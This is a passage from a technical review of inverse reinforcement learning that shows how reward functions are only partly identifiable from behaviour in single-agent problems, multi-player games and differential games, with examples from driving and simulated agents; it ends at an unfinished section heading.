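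A change in how the environment responds to actions creates another problem if rewards can depend on an action's outcome. Suppose switching works only half the time. A reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure averages 1 per attempt, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 2 for failure. The agent's behaviour depends only on the average, so an observer can't tell the two reward functions apart. If switching later becomes reliable, the first gives 2 per attempt and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the outcome probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour can have any average value in the new environment.

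### What restricting the reward buys

The observer can shrink the feasible set by assuming the reward has a simple form. For example, if the reward can't depend on the outcome of an action, the problem with unreliable switching disappears, although the ambiguity from potential shaping usually remains.

A stronger assumption is that the reward depends only on the current state. In the two-state example, being in B must then be worth 1.54 more than being in A, and the reward is fixed except for a constant added to both states. With γ at 0, an agent with this reward would choose at random, because its action affects only its next state and can't change its current reward. It would therefore switch from A 50% of the time, compared with 80% under the plain reward and 0.05% under the deposit reward.

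Cao and colleagues found the conditions under which a state-only reward exists and is unique. Many policies can't be explained by any state-only reward. If the agent switched from A to B 80% of the time but stayed in B only 60% of the time, its two choices would imply different values for being in B. The assumption that reward depends only on the state is therefore partly testable. The reward is unique only if the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied states. If the environment forced the agent to alternate between two groups of states, adding 1 to every reward in one group and subtracting 1/γ from every reward in the other would leave its behaviour unchanged.

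A state-only reward can fit the behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. The plain reward, for example, depends on the action but produces the same behaviour as a state-only reward. For a joystick player, assuming a state-only reward means assuming that effort does not reduce the player's reward.

Another option is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Cao and colleagues analyse a continuous problem in which the reward is quadratic in the state s and the action a. In general, this reward has six coefficients, for s², sa, a², s, a and a constant. The agent's policy is a bell curve with only three parameters, two for how its centre depends on the state and one for its width, so at least three coefficients remain free. If the observer assumes that only s² and a² matter, as in the joystick example with the centre line, the policy is normally enough to determine both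 weights when λ is known. But the observer has to choose the features before seeing any behaviour, and can't use this method to discover that the agent cares about something else.

### Choosing one reward, reporting them all or averaging

When assumptions about the reward's form leave more than one candidate, the observer can still pick one by a rule, such as Ng and Russell's preference for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Other rules are less explicit. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly treat v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent doesn't look ahead. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most popular algorithms pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the true reward. The user gets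 no estimate of how serious the consequences of a wrong choice would be.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer to keep the whole feasible set and choose the answer whose worst possible error is smallest. They call that error the "uninformativeness" of the data for the question being asked. In the two-state example, the data are perfectly informative about how much better it is to enter B and stay there than to stay in A forever, because every reward in the set gives a difference of 13.9. The data are useless for predicting how often the agent will switch from A when γ is 0, because different choices of v give every probability between 0 and 100%. The safest guess is 50%, which could be wrong by almost 50 percentage points.

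Limiting the size of the rewards can narrow the possible answers. If all four rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the answers range from 45% to 84%. If the limits are −10 and 10, the answers again range from almost 0% to almost 100%. The range therefore depends heavily on the limits, and the observed behaviour doesn't determine what the limits should be.

Data from other agents with the same reward might shrink the set of reward functions that fit, but more data about the same agent in the same environment would not. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines behaviour from several imperfect demonstrators. The method rules out every reward function under which at least one demonstrator's behaviour would be too far from optimal.

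The third response is to average over the feasible set. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) look for the policy with the smallest average shortfall from the optimum across the set. Because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of rewards, this is the optimal policy for the average reward function, which they call the centroid.

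The average depends on how much weight each reward function gets. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They instead limit the values of states and the differences between actions, which gives every relevant policy the same weight in the original environment. The average, or centroid, then has a simple formula. For a softmax agent, it is log π(a|s), apart from rescaling, because positive and negative values of v cancel out. For a perfect agent, it assigns a reward of 1 to the action the agent takes in each state it visits and 0 to the alternatives.

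These centroids reward an agent for repeating the actions it took before. In one simulation, the demonstrator moved right for a few steps across a 10-by-10 grid and then stopped. Lazzati and Metelli then reversed the controls, so that the action for "right" moved the agent left. The policy based on the centroid still favoured the demonstrator's original actions in the same squares. That would be correct if the demonstrator cared about the actions themselves, but wrong if it was trying to reach the square where it stopped, which now required the opposite action. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge earlier findings that log π(a|s) can cause errors in new environments. Their method is also limited to problems small enough to list every state, which excludes continuous joystick play for now.

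In the two-state example, the centroid is the plain reward. At γ = 0, a softmax agent with this reward would switch from A 80% of the time, while one rewarded only for being in B would switch 50% of the time. Both rewards fit the behaviour at γ = 0.9 equally well, so deciding between them would require a new observation, such as the agent's choices under a different discount factor.

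## What does a second player add to the ambiguity?

In the two-state example, the reward depended only on the agent's own state and action. When two players act at once, each player's reward can also depend on what the other does. The observer has more reward values to infer, but still sees only how each player acts.

Suppose player 1 chooses between a safe action, which always pays 0.5, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on whether player 2 simultaneously goes left or right. Player 2 goes each way half the time. The risky action might pay 2 against left and 0 against right, which we write as (2,0), or it might pay (0,2) or (1,1). In every case it pays 1 on average, which is 0.5 more than the safe action. Under the softmax rule with λ = 0.5, player 1 therefore takes the risky action 73% of the time whichever payoffs are correct, and more data against this opponent would not reveal which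 ones are.

Data from play against a different opponent would distinguish between the three possibilities. If player 2 went left 80% of the time, the three averages would become 1.6, 0.4 and 1. Player 1 would then take the risk 90%, 45% or 73% of the time, depending on which possibility is true.

### Only the average affects behaviour

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general form for games with many states in which both players follow the softmax rule. Let μ be player 1's policy, ν player 2's policy, and R(s,a,b) player 1's reward when player 1 takes action a and player 2 takes action b. Then

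Σ_b ν(b|s) R(s,a,b) = λ log μ(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where E is the average over player 2's actions and the possible next states. The right-hand side is the single-agent formula again, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains. But the single-agent formula gave the reward itself, and this one gives only the reward's average over player 2's actions.

The number of unknowns therefore grows much faster than the number of observations. In a one-step game where each player has ten actions, player 1's reward function contains 100 payoffs, but player 1's policy provides just nine independent numbers. A single agent with ten actions would have ten payoffs, and the same nine numbers would determine them up to a constant.

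In the dot-and-bar game with λ = 0.5, the dot-player aims for the top about 60% of the time because a success there pays double. A dot-player that simply got an extra 0.2 for aiming at the top, whatever the bar did, would behave the same way. An observer who settled on the second explanation would miss that the bar matters, and could discover the mistake only if the bar-player changed its policy. If the bar-player guarded the top 90% of the time, the dot-player with the double payoff would aim there about 20% of the time, while the one with the fixed bonus would still do so 60% of the time.

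A reward that is correct on average against one policy can be wrong against another, which may partly explain why the naively learned rewards that Fu and colleagues tested worked badly against unfamiliar players.

The observer may not even be able to tell whether the players are on the same side. Suppose two players each choose left or right with equal probability. This is an equilibrium of a fully cooperative game in which both gain a point whenever their choices match. It is also an equilibrium of a zero-sum game in which one player wins a point from the other when the choices match and loses a point to the other when they differ. Bergerault and colleagues note that an observer sometimes can't tell these two kinds of game apart from the players' feasible reward sets alone.

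### Players who never make mistakes

A Nash equilibrium can reveal even less, because the players may never take some actions. For example, in Freihaut and Ramponi's version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt the stag, 1 each if both hunt hares, and nothing if they choose differently. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares.

Suppose an observer only ever sees the two hunters hunt the stag together. This shows that neither would gain by switching to hares while the other hunts the stag. The payoffs when the other hunter goes for hares could still take any values. In one game that fits these observations, the stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so hunting hares together is no longer an equilibrium. In another, both hunters lose 10 if they both go for hares, and it becomes an equilibrium for one to hunt the stag while the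 other hunts hares. If one hunter switched to hares permanently, the other would follow in the original game but keep hunting the stag in both alternatives.

Even a correct reward function doesn't determine which equilibrium the players of a game will reach, and two equilibria of the same game can have very different payoffs. In a single-agent problem, all optimal policies earn the same total reward. Freihaut and Ramponi consider admitting only rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the original game, but concede that this is impractical because finding even one equilibrium is generally intractable.

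They instead use softmax equilibria, in which every action has some probability, so every payoff has some influence. In their example, the hunters have the same payoffs, but one is twice as noisy. The noisier hunter hunts the stag 78% of the time, and the other 89%. An observer who knows the noise levels can work out that a hunter loses about 3 by abandoning a partner who hunts the stag, and gains about 1 by joining a partner who hunts hares. Neither alternative game fits these numbers.

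Much of this success comes from assuming that the hunters have the same payoffs. Each hunter faces a partner with a different policy, so observing both is like observing one hunter with two different partners. If the hunters were equally noisy and hunted the stag equally often, the two observations would be identical and the observer would have one equation for two unknowns.

Freihaut and Ramponi also say that the softmax equilibrium is unique, but this is true only with enough noise. With λ = 0.2 for both hunters, the original stag hunt has one softmax equilibrium in which they almost always hunt the stag and another in which they do so less than 1% of the time. An observer who had recovered the payoffs exactly would still have to find out which equilibrium the hunters would reach.

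Assumptions about the form of the reward can replace some of the missing data. Freihaut and Ramponi study rewards that are the sum of two parts, one for each player's action. In a one-step game, player 1's policy reveals only the part that depends on player 1's own action, up to a constant, because player 1 can't influence the other part. If the game is also zero-sum, player 2's policy reveals the missing part, because whatever player 2 gains from an action, player 1 loses. Neither assumption suits the dot-and-bar game as described, where the value of aiming for the top depends on where the bar is and the payoffs do not sum to zero. For rewards with a limited number of parameters, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives algebraic conditions for a unique answer.

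Rare actions make estimation harder. To isolate player 1's payoff against one of player 2's actions, the observer has to divide by the probability of that action, which magnifies any error when the probability is small. Freihaut and Ramponi's upper bound on the data needed grows with the inverse fourth power of the probability of the rarest action, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16.

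### Costs that fit continuous play

A joystick player chooses from a continuous range of actions, so the possible actions can't be counted. In linear-quadratic differential games, however, engineers can still calculate the whole set of cost functions that fit a pair of strategies.

The first step is to estimate each player's gain by fitting a line to the recorded states and controls using least squares. Günther and colleagues prove that this recovers the gains exactly if the players use fixed gains and the state varies enough during the recording.

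The next step uses the coupled Riccati equations, which link the gains to the costs. For each player, one equation requires the remaining cost to fall at the rate the player incurs cost now. That rate depends on how both players move the state. A second equation sets the player's gain at the point where pushing harder would add as much effort cost now as it would save in later cost. Finding the gains from known costs requires solving all these equations together.

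The inverse problem is easier because, once the observer knows the gains, each player's equations are linear in that player's own cost weights and don't contain the other player's. The observer can therefore calculate each player's solution set separately, and any cost function in one set can be paired with any in the other.

Günther and colleagues demonstrate this with two players who control a single variable. Each player has three cost weights: one on the variable, one on the player's own effort and one on the other player's effort. The observed gains provide only one equation per player, so each player's possible weights form a plane. Günther and colleagues drew 1,000 admissible cost functions for each player, none of them the true one, and found that all one million pairs reproduced the observed gains to within rounding error.

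Because the two sets are independent, learning player 2's true cost function would not help an observer identify player 1's unless the observer had a reason to link the two, such as an assumption that the game is zero-sum.

### Three attitudes to an opponent's effort

A smaller example needs only a line of algebra. Let the state x change at the rate u₁ + u₂, with each player using a fixed gain, so that u₁ = −k₁x and u₂ = −k₂x. Player 1's cost builds up at the rate

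qx² + u₁² + ru₂².

Player 1's own effort has a weight of 1, which sets the scale. The weight r on player 2's effort is called a cross-cost. Player 1 is indifferent to player 2's effort if r is zero, wants to reduce it if r is positive, and wants to increase it if r is negative.

Since u₂ is −k₂x, the term ru₂² equals rk₂²x². For player 1, it has exactly the same effect as a larger or smaller weight on x². Player 1 therefore faces an ordinary single-player problem with a weight of q + rk₂², and the best response is

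k₁ = −k₂ + √(k₂² + q + rk₂²).

Suppose the observer measures k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 1. The formula then implies only that q + r = 3. The table lists three of the possible pairs of q and r, with the gain each predicts for player 1 against a new opponent whose gain is 1.5.

| q | r | Attitude to player 2's effort | Player 1's gain when k₂ = 1 | Player 1's gain when k₂ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Indifferent | 1 | 0.79 |
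| 1 | 2 | Wants to spare it | 1 | 1.28 |
| 5 | −2 | Wants to cause it | 1 | 0.16 |

An indifferent player 1 can work a little less against the harder-working opponent. A considerate player 1 works harder to bring x to zero sooner, which leaves less work for player 2. A spiteful player 1 does very little, leaving x away from zero for longer so that player 2 has to keep pushing.

The same trade-off exists in larger games. *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games* (Martirosyan and Cao, 2023) gives the general formula for exchanging cross-costs for costs on the state without changing any player's gains. *The Inverse Problem of Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Huang, Zhang and Zhu, 2022) proves that if non-negative cross-costs can explain an equilibrium, some cost functions without cross-costs can explain it too. A single equilibrium can therefore never provide evidence against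 the assumption that the players are indifferent to each other's effort.

In the earlier example of the bar-player chasing a fleeing dot, the ratio of nine between the weights on distance and effort depended on this assumption. The dot fled at four times the gap, so with a cross-cost r the same behaviour implies only that q + 16r = 9. A bar-player with q = 1 and r = 0.5, who cares much less about the gap and would rather the dot-player did not work so hard, would chase in the same way.

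Some behaviour contradicts the model, and Huang and colleagues give a test for whether any non-negative costs can explain a set of gains. For instance, if the dot flees at four times the gap and q and r are non-negative, the formula gives a chasing gain of at least eight, so a bar-player that chased at seven times the gap would fail the test.

Günther and colleagues require cross-costs to be non-negative and the weight on the state to be positive, so their solution set for the example in the table would include the first two rows but not the third. This restriction may be reasonable for people who share control of a machine, but in a competitive game it rules out, before anyone looks at the data, a player who benefits from making the opponent exert effort.

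In this example, observing player 1 against one more opponent is enough to determine q and r. If player 1's gain against an opponent with k₂ = 1.5 is 1.28, the formula gives q + 2.25r = 5.5. Combined with q + r = 3, this gives q = 1 and r = 2. The two opponents' gains must differ enough for the result to be useful. If player 1 is really indifferent (r = 0), overestimating its gain against the new opponent by 0.05 shifts the inferred r by about 0.2 when that opponent's gain is 1.5, but by about 1 when it is 1.1.

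The calculation also assumes that player 1 keeps the same costs and has found the best response to the new opponent. A player who kept a gain of 1 out of habit would appear to have an r of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues showed that experimenters can vary a monkey's opponent in a joystick game, but such a test would also require checking that the monkey had adapted.

### A driver and an automatic steering system

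The inferred sign of a cross-cost can be wrong in a realistic problem too. Kumar and Reddy (2026), in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, simulated a driver and an automatic system sharing a steering wheel to keep a car in its lane. Each player had eight cost weights, but the observed strategies supplied at most two equations per player, so at least six dimensions of uncertainty remained for each.

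In the true cost function, the automatic system had a weight of 1.0 on the driver's effort, so its cost fell when the driver worked less. Kumar and Reddy recovered a weight of −0.709, which would mean that its cost fell when the driver worked more. Rescaling the costs can't reverse a sign, so the two functions give the system opposite objectives for the driver's effort, yet both fit the observed steering perfectly.

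The recovered costs also had a second equilibrium, which the true costs did not. In the observed equilibrium, both players corrected errors in the car's heading, with the automatic system doing most of the correcting. In the second, the driver corrected them more than three times as strongly as in the first, while the automatic system pushed the wheel the wrong way. Someone using the recovered costs to predict how the pair would drive could therefore be wrong even if the car and the players had not changed.

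Kumar and Reddy then added the correct information that the costs contained no weights on products of different variables. This removed the second equilibrium and made the cross-cost positive. But the estimated weight on heading errors in the automatic system's cost was −1.355 instead of 2.0, which would mean that heading errors lowered its cost.

They also tested what happens when the observer gets the physics wrong. In their model, the steering angle responds instantly to the force on the wheel. When they treated it as taking time to respond, the method recovered costs that represented a physical constraint as a preference. These costs had four equilibria, and none of them matched the observed driving.

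### Separating altruism from a player's own reward

Instead of leaving a player's attitude to others as one more unknown weight, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, build it into the reward. In their model, what player i maximises is

rᵢ(s,aᵢ) + αᵢ × (the average of the other players' own rewards).

The first term is the player's own reward, and αᵢ is the player's level of altruism. A player with α = 0 is purely selfish. One with α = 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with α = −1 values reducing that average as much as increasing its own reward. A two-player game is fully cooperative if both players have α = 1 and zero-sum if both have α = −1. The cross-cost r in the scalar example is closely related to α. If player 2's own cost includes u₂², and player 1 gives player 2's costs a weight of α,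 then r equals α.

The model makes three strong assumptions: that the players know each other's own rewards, that each player is equally altruistic towards everyone, and that a player's own reward depends only on the state and that player's action. The last assumption excludes the example with the risky action, whose payoff depended on what player 2 did at the same moment. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that the state can include such interactions instead.

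Observing one group identifies the players' own rewards only up to potential shaping, even if the observer knows every α. Villin and Dimitrakakis solve this by observing each player in two groups with different partners. New partners change how the state responds to the player's actions, so the observer effectively sees the same player in two environments. An observer who overestimates a player's altruism can compensate by adjusting the player's own reward to fit one group, but the same adjustment fails with different partners.

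Their main theorem says that if the two groups lead to sufficiently different responses for every player, the observer can identify each α exactly and each player's own reward up to a constant. In a two-player game, three players who take turns in pairs can be enough. The theorem also assumes that the players are in a softmax equilibrium and that the observer knows the noise level and how the environment works.

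For practical use, Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to each possible reward function. The first calculates the softmax equilibrium for each candidate and compares it with the data. The second estimates the players' policies, then gives higher probability to reward functions under which each policy is close to a softmax response to the others. The second method takes much less computation because it doesn't calculate equilibria.

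They tested the methods on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, on a scale where random guessing has an error of 1. In these games, data from different groups helped the second method much more than the first. With the same total amount of data, the second method's error in estimating altruism fell from 0.352 with one group to 0.024 with four different groups. The first method was already accurate with one group, and its error fell only from 0.059 to 0.040.

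In a second experiment, simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. The chefs were all selfish or slightly spiteful, with α between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' own rewards, then used them to build an artificial partner with any chosen level of altruism, from extremely hostile to extremely generous. This is a demanding test because the partner has to behave in ways that no chef in the data did.

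When the method learned from all three pairs of chefs, the new partner affected its teammate's welfare almost exactly as a partner built from the true rewards would. The average error was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the method learned from only one pair and 0.450 for an existing method that also learned from one pair. Making the existing method's partner more altruistic did not improve the teammate's welfare, and sometimes reduced it, because the partner's estimate of the teammate's rewards was wrong.

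In both experiments, the simulated players had rewards of exactly the form the model assumes. One especially important assumption is that each player treats all partners equally. If a chef is kind to one colleague and spiteful to another, the chef's α changes with the partner, and the observer would be comparing two different objectives while assuming they were the same.

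## How are rewards inferred from continuous trajectories of interacting players?

The exact solution sets for differential games depend on linear dynamics, quadratic costs and fixed gains, and few real interactions have all three. When two drivers approach the same junction, for example, the cost of being close to the other car is negligible at 50 metres and enormous at one metre, which no quadratic function can match. Researchers therefore fit the costs numerically. They usually assume that they know the dynamics (how each control moves the players) and that each player's cost is a weighted sum of named features in which only the weights are unknown. The features might include deviation from a preferred speed, closeness to the other player, and effort.

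Mehr and colleagues note that this approach needs less data than representing the cost with a neural network. But if the researchers leave out a relevant feature, the weights may shift to compensate.

### Adjusting the weights until the behaviour fits

*General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021) extended an efficient single-player method to several players, each with a separate reward function. The algorithm starts with a guess at the feature weights, such as 1 for every feature.

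It then approximates the game around the recorded path. At each time step, it replaces the reward with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature at the recorded point, and replaces the dynamics with a linear function. This gives a linear-quadratic game, which is easy to solve but accurate only near the path.

The algorithm solves this game backwards from the last time step. Under the softmax rule, a quadratic Q makes each player's policy a bell curve. The centre of the curve is the player's best push given the average pushes of the others, so the algorithm must find all the players' centres together. The curve is narrower when Q falls faster on either side of the centre, so players vary their pushes less when deviating from it would lose them more reward. The algorithm then uses these policies to calculate the value of each state and moves back one step.

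Once the algorithm reaches the start, it has a probability for every push the players made. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the combined probability of all these pushes, changes the weights in the direction that raises that probability, and repeats the whole process until the weights settle.

Mehr and colleagues use a similar approximation but a different comparison. For each guess at the weights, they start from a rough path and repeat the approximation until the path stops changing. They then simulate play under the resulting noisy equilibrium and update each weight by the rule

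new weight = old weight − step size × (feature's average in the data − feature's average in the simulation).

For instance, if the real players came closer together than the simulated ones, the algorithm lowers the weight on closeness. It updates one player at a time and recomputes the equilibrium after each update.

### Tests against known weights

Only simulations allow a direct check of the inferred weights, because the true weights of real players are unknown. *Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020), an earlier version of the Neumeyer paper, simulated two players walking to a shared goal. The reward had three weights, on distance from the goal, effort, and an interaction term that encouraged the players to make opposite movements. From 2,000 trials, the algorithm recovered all the weights to the one decimal place reported, both when the players shared a reward function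 and when they had different ones.

The simulated players fitted the algorithm's assumptions exactly, so this test shows that the calculation works when the features, dynamics and choice model are correct. Giving both players' effort the same weight in each player's reward also helped, because it ruled out the trade-off between caring about the state and caring about the other player's effort.

The researchers then violated some of the assumptions. This changed the results because the overall size of the inferred weights depends on how much the players' movements vary. Suppose a push of u in the final time step costs ½wu². With λ = 1, the softmax rule gives pushes with a variance of 1/w, so an observer who measures a variance of 0.25 infers a weight of 4. Anything else that makes the movements more variable will make the inferred weight too small.

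In one test, the simulated players could coordinate perfectly, so that when one made an unusually large movement, the other cancelled it out. This let the variance of their movements be 1.9 times as large. Because the algorithm assumed that the players acted independently, it attributed the extra variance to weaker preferences and recovered weights about half the correct size (0.1, 0.5 and 1.6 instead of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0).

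In another test, Muench and colleagues applied the original single-player method to each player in turn, treating the other as an obstacle on a fixed path. The table gives the midpoints of the results from three runs.

| Weight | True value | Two-player method | Other player treated as an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: distance | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Player 1: effort | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
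| Player 1: interaction | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.95 |
| Player 2: distance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Player 2: effort | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Player 2: interaction | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.05 |

All the weights are too small, but by different amounts, so the method also got the trade-offs between features wrong. A likely reason is that treating the other player's path as fixed implies that each player knows the other's movements in advance and can adjust to them. The simulated players could not do this, so some of their movement looked like extra noise.

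The quadratic approximation can cause a similar error. In a simulated zebra crossing, the car's reward for avoiding the pedestrian was not quadratic, and the approximate policy varied less than the policy from a more exact calculation. An algorithm that used the approximation to infer reward weights from such data might have to make them too small to match the real variation. Muench and colleagues used the crossing only to predict behaviour from given rewards, and found that a pedestrian who valued the car's progress hurried across. They left real traffic data to future work.

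Mehr and colleagues tested their method on two or three simulated players who had to reach their goals without colliding. They knew the true weights but did not report the error in the inferred weights. Instead, they compared the players' behaviour under the inferred and true costs from new starting positions. With two players, their method matched the true distribution of every feature better than the obstacle method did. With three, the obstacle method matched effort better in one of the two tests. Mehr and colleagues take similar feature distributions as a sign that the learned costs are close to the true ones. Matching behaviour from new starting positions rules out some wrong costs, but other wrong costs could produce the same behaviour from those positions.

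### Noisy recordings and several equilibria

Real recordings contain measurement errors, which add to the apparent variation. If the true weight in the earlier example is 4, measurement errors with a variance of 0.25 raise the total variance from 0.25 to 0.5, and an observer who ignores the errors infers a weight of 2. Random disturbances to the movement itself cause a related problem, so *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* estimates the size of the noise together with the cost weights.

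Some faster methods avoid solving the game repeatedly by looking for weights under which the recorded path comes closest to satisfying the conditions for an optimum. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) points out that these methods need complete observations, which limits their practical use. Other methods report how uncertain the answer is. For two-player differential games, *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) infers a probability distribution over possible costs instead of a single set of weights.

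As in the stag hunt, the same costs can also allow several equilibria. For example, when two cars meet at a junction, either could go first. An algorithm that simulates the wrong equilibrium will produce trajectories that differ greatly from the recording, and may then change weights that were already correct. Neumeyer and colleagues largely avoid this by approximating the game around the recorded path, so they only consider the equilibrium nearby.

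*Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2025) treats each recorded path as a sample from the paths the player might have taken. A neural network is first trained on individual paths to generate those each player might take if the others were absent. A second network assigns a cost to each pair of paths. The algorithm repeatedly lowers the probability of paths that conflict with the other players' likely paths until it reaches an equilibrium, then adjusts the second network to bring the likely paths closer to the recorded ones.

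Sun and colleagues tested this on five simulated agents crossing a circle 8 metres wide. A robot using their model collided in 1% of trials, or 2% when they added errors to the recorded positions. A robot that knew the true costs never collided. One that used only the first network collided in 8% of trials, and one that ignored the other agents collided in 17%.

These results show that the model is useful for steering a robot through a group, even though its structure differs from that of the game that generated the data, but not that it recovered the agents' objectives. Each simulated agent had its own balance between reaching its goal and keeping its distance, which Sun and colleagues did not try to infer. The first network also learned from paths that agents took while avoiding each other, so it probably learned some of the avoidance that the second network was meant to capture. *Structured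 Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) likewise learned the cost with a neural network and evaluated the result by behaviour. In simulated navigation, its policy performed about as well as the true one.

### Merging and cutting in

Mehr and colleagues also applied their method to 87 recordings of cars joining a motorway in China. They treated the merging car and the car behind it as players, and the car in front as an obstacle. The features covered progress, comfort and safety.

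Over five seconds, the two-player model predicted positions more accurately than the obstacle model and about as accurately as the intelligent driver model, a standard hand-designed model of how drivers follow the car ahead. It was less accurate than the obstacle model on spacing. The merging car and the one behind it were actually 7.4 metres apart on average, compared with 8.7 metres in the two-player model and 7.0 metres in the obstacle model. The comparison cannot show whether the weights were right, and it gives little indication of how well the models would predict new merges, because the researchers appear to have fitted and tested them on the same 87.

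*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) used drone recordings of German motorways to study a single decision, whether a driver would cut into a small gap in the next lane. In Song's game, this driver chooses whether to cut in, the driver behind the gap chooses whether to yield, and both follow the softmax rule. Song fitted weights on features such as safety, comfort and efficiency.

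The most accurate of Song's four models classified 76.4% of the test cases correctly, compared with 78.5% for always predicting that the driver would stay in lane. Song reasonably argues that overall accuracy is a poor measure when the aim is to catch a dangerous but less common event. A different version detected 49% of the cut-ins, and 42% of its cut-in predictions were correct.

Song also reports a large improvement over an older game-theoretic model, which supposedly detected 39% of cut-ins while only 4.4% of its cut-in predictions were correct. This comparison is unreliable because those figures are impossible if 21.5% of the test cases were cut-ins, as in the dataset overall. With a 39% detection rate, nearly 10% of the older model's cut-in predictions would have been correct even if it had predicted a cut-in every time a driver stayed in lane.

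Song presents the weights as insights into drivers' priorities, but the fitting procedure makes this doubtful. It restricted each weight to between −2 and 2, and several ended up at exactly 2, including those on safety when cutting in and on comfort when staying. These values mainly reflect the limit Song chose. The procedure also gave extra importance to cut-ins during training, to push their predicted probability above their real frequency. Inferring preferences from these inflated probabilities would exaggerate how much drivers like cutting in.

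The game also has no effect on the predictions of Song's three main models, because they assume that cutting in is worth the same amount, U, whether or not the other driver yields. If the other driver yields with probability p, the expected value is pU + (1 − p)U, which equals U for any p. The models therefore reduce to one driver making a choice alone, and no record of that driver's choices could reveal the other driver's weights.

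### Good predictions from uncertain weights

Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough of these driving tests in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*. They fitted a differential game to 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C. Each driver had ten parameters, including weights on speed, acceleration, steering, following distance and possible conflicts with crossing traffic, and a delay in noticing what other cars did. For one driver at a time, they tried 28 settings of these parameters, solved the game for each, and kept a new setting only if it brought the simulated paths closer to the recorded ones. They went through all the drivers twice.

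The fitted game reproduced the recorded paths with an average error of 1 metre, but the fitting used each vehicle's real end point and arrival time. To test prediction, Khakpour and colleagues gave the model only each vehicle's starting state and route. They also replaced the driver's own parameters with the average for other drivers making the same manoeuvre at the same type of junction. They ran the same test on two variants of the model with the same features but different assumptions about how drivers interact.

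| Assumption about drivers | Error when fitted (m) | Error when predicting (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Each minimises its own cost and anticipates the others | 1.00 | 7.45 |
| Each minimises its own cost but treats the others' paths as fixed | 1.03 | 7.78 |
| All minimise the group's total cost | 1.05 | 7.77 |

With ten adjustable parameters per driver, all three assumptions fitted the recordings almost equally well, even though one of them treats the drivers as a team. They differed more clearly in prediction. Compared with the model that treated other paths as fixed, the game model reduced the error by 0.47 metres for drivers who had another car nearby and by only 0.07 metres for the rest, as one would expect if drivers anticipate each other. The game model also predicted better than a single-player IRL model (error of 8.38 metres) and SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator (11.06 metres).

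The advantage depended on the test. When Khakpour and colleagues told the models where each vehicle would end up, but not when, none of the differences in position error was significant. In the 42 traffic scenes they set aside for testing, adding the interaction terms with average weights did not significantly improve the predictions.

The researchers then checked which parameters the recordings could determine. For 120 vehicles, they varied one parameter at a time across its whole range and measured how much the fit got worse. The weights on speed and acceleration passed this test for at least 94% of drivers. The weight on avoiding conflicts failed for 71% of the drivers it applied to, because the recorded cars rarely came close enough for it to matter. Even the weights that passed may be less certain than they appear, since varying one parameter at a time can't detect when two weights compensate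 for each other.

This makes some apparent differences between drivers hard to interpret. At the junction without traffic lights, the median conflict weight for drivers going straight on was 199, compared with 68 at the junctions with lights. Khakpour and colleagues call such differences descriptive because the groups were small. A more serious problem is that, for most drivers, very different conflict weights would have fitted equally well.

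Yet this weight matters in situations that the recordings did not contain. In 93 simulated encounters where two cars would reach the same point within two seconds of each other, raising the weight from 10 to 1,000 reduced the collision rate from 48% to 12%. Two models that fitted the recorded traffic equally well could therefore make very different predictions about a near miss.

Khakpour and colleagues eventually stopped inferring the conflict and steering weights from drivers' behaviour and set both to the top of their allowed ranges, to make the simulated driving safer and more comfortable. The model then predicted the recorded vehicles slightly better than it had with the inferred weights, with the average error falling from 7.45 to 7.29 metres.

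## Do the methods recover the known rewards of trained agents?

Agents trained by reinforcement learning allow a more direct test than recorded drivers do, because their reward is known. Researchers train agents on a chosen reward, record their play, and compare that reward with the one the IRL method infers from the recordings alone. Because these agents learn by trial and error, they may not fit the method's choice model exactly, unlike simulated players generated from the method's own equations.

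### How to score an inferred reward

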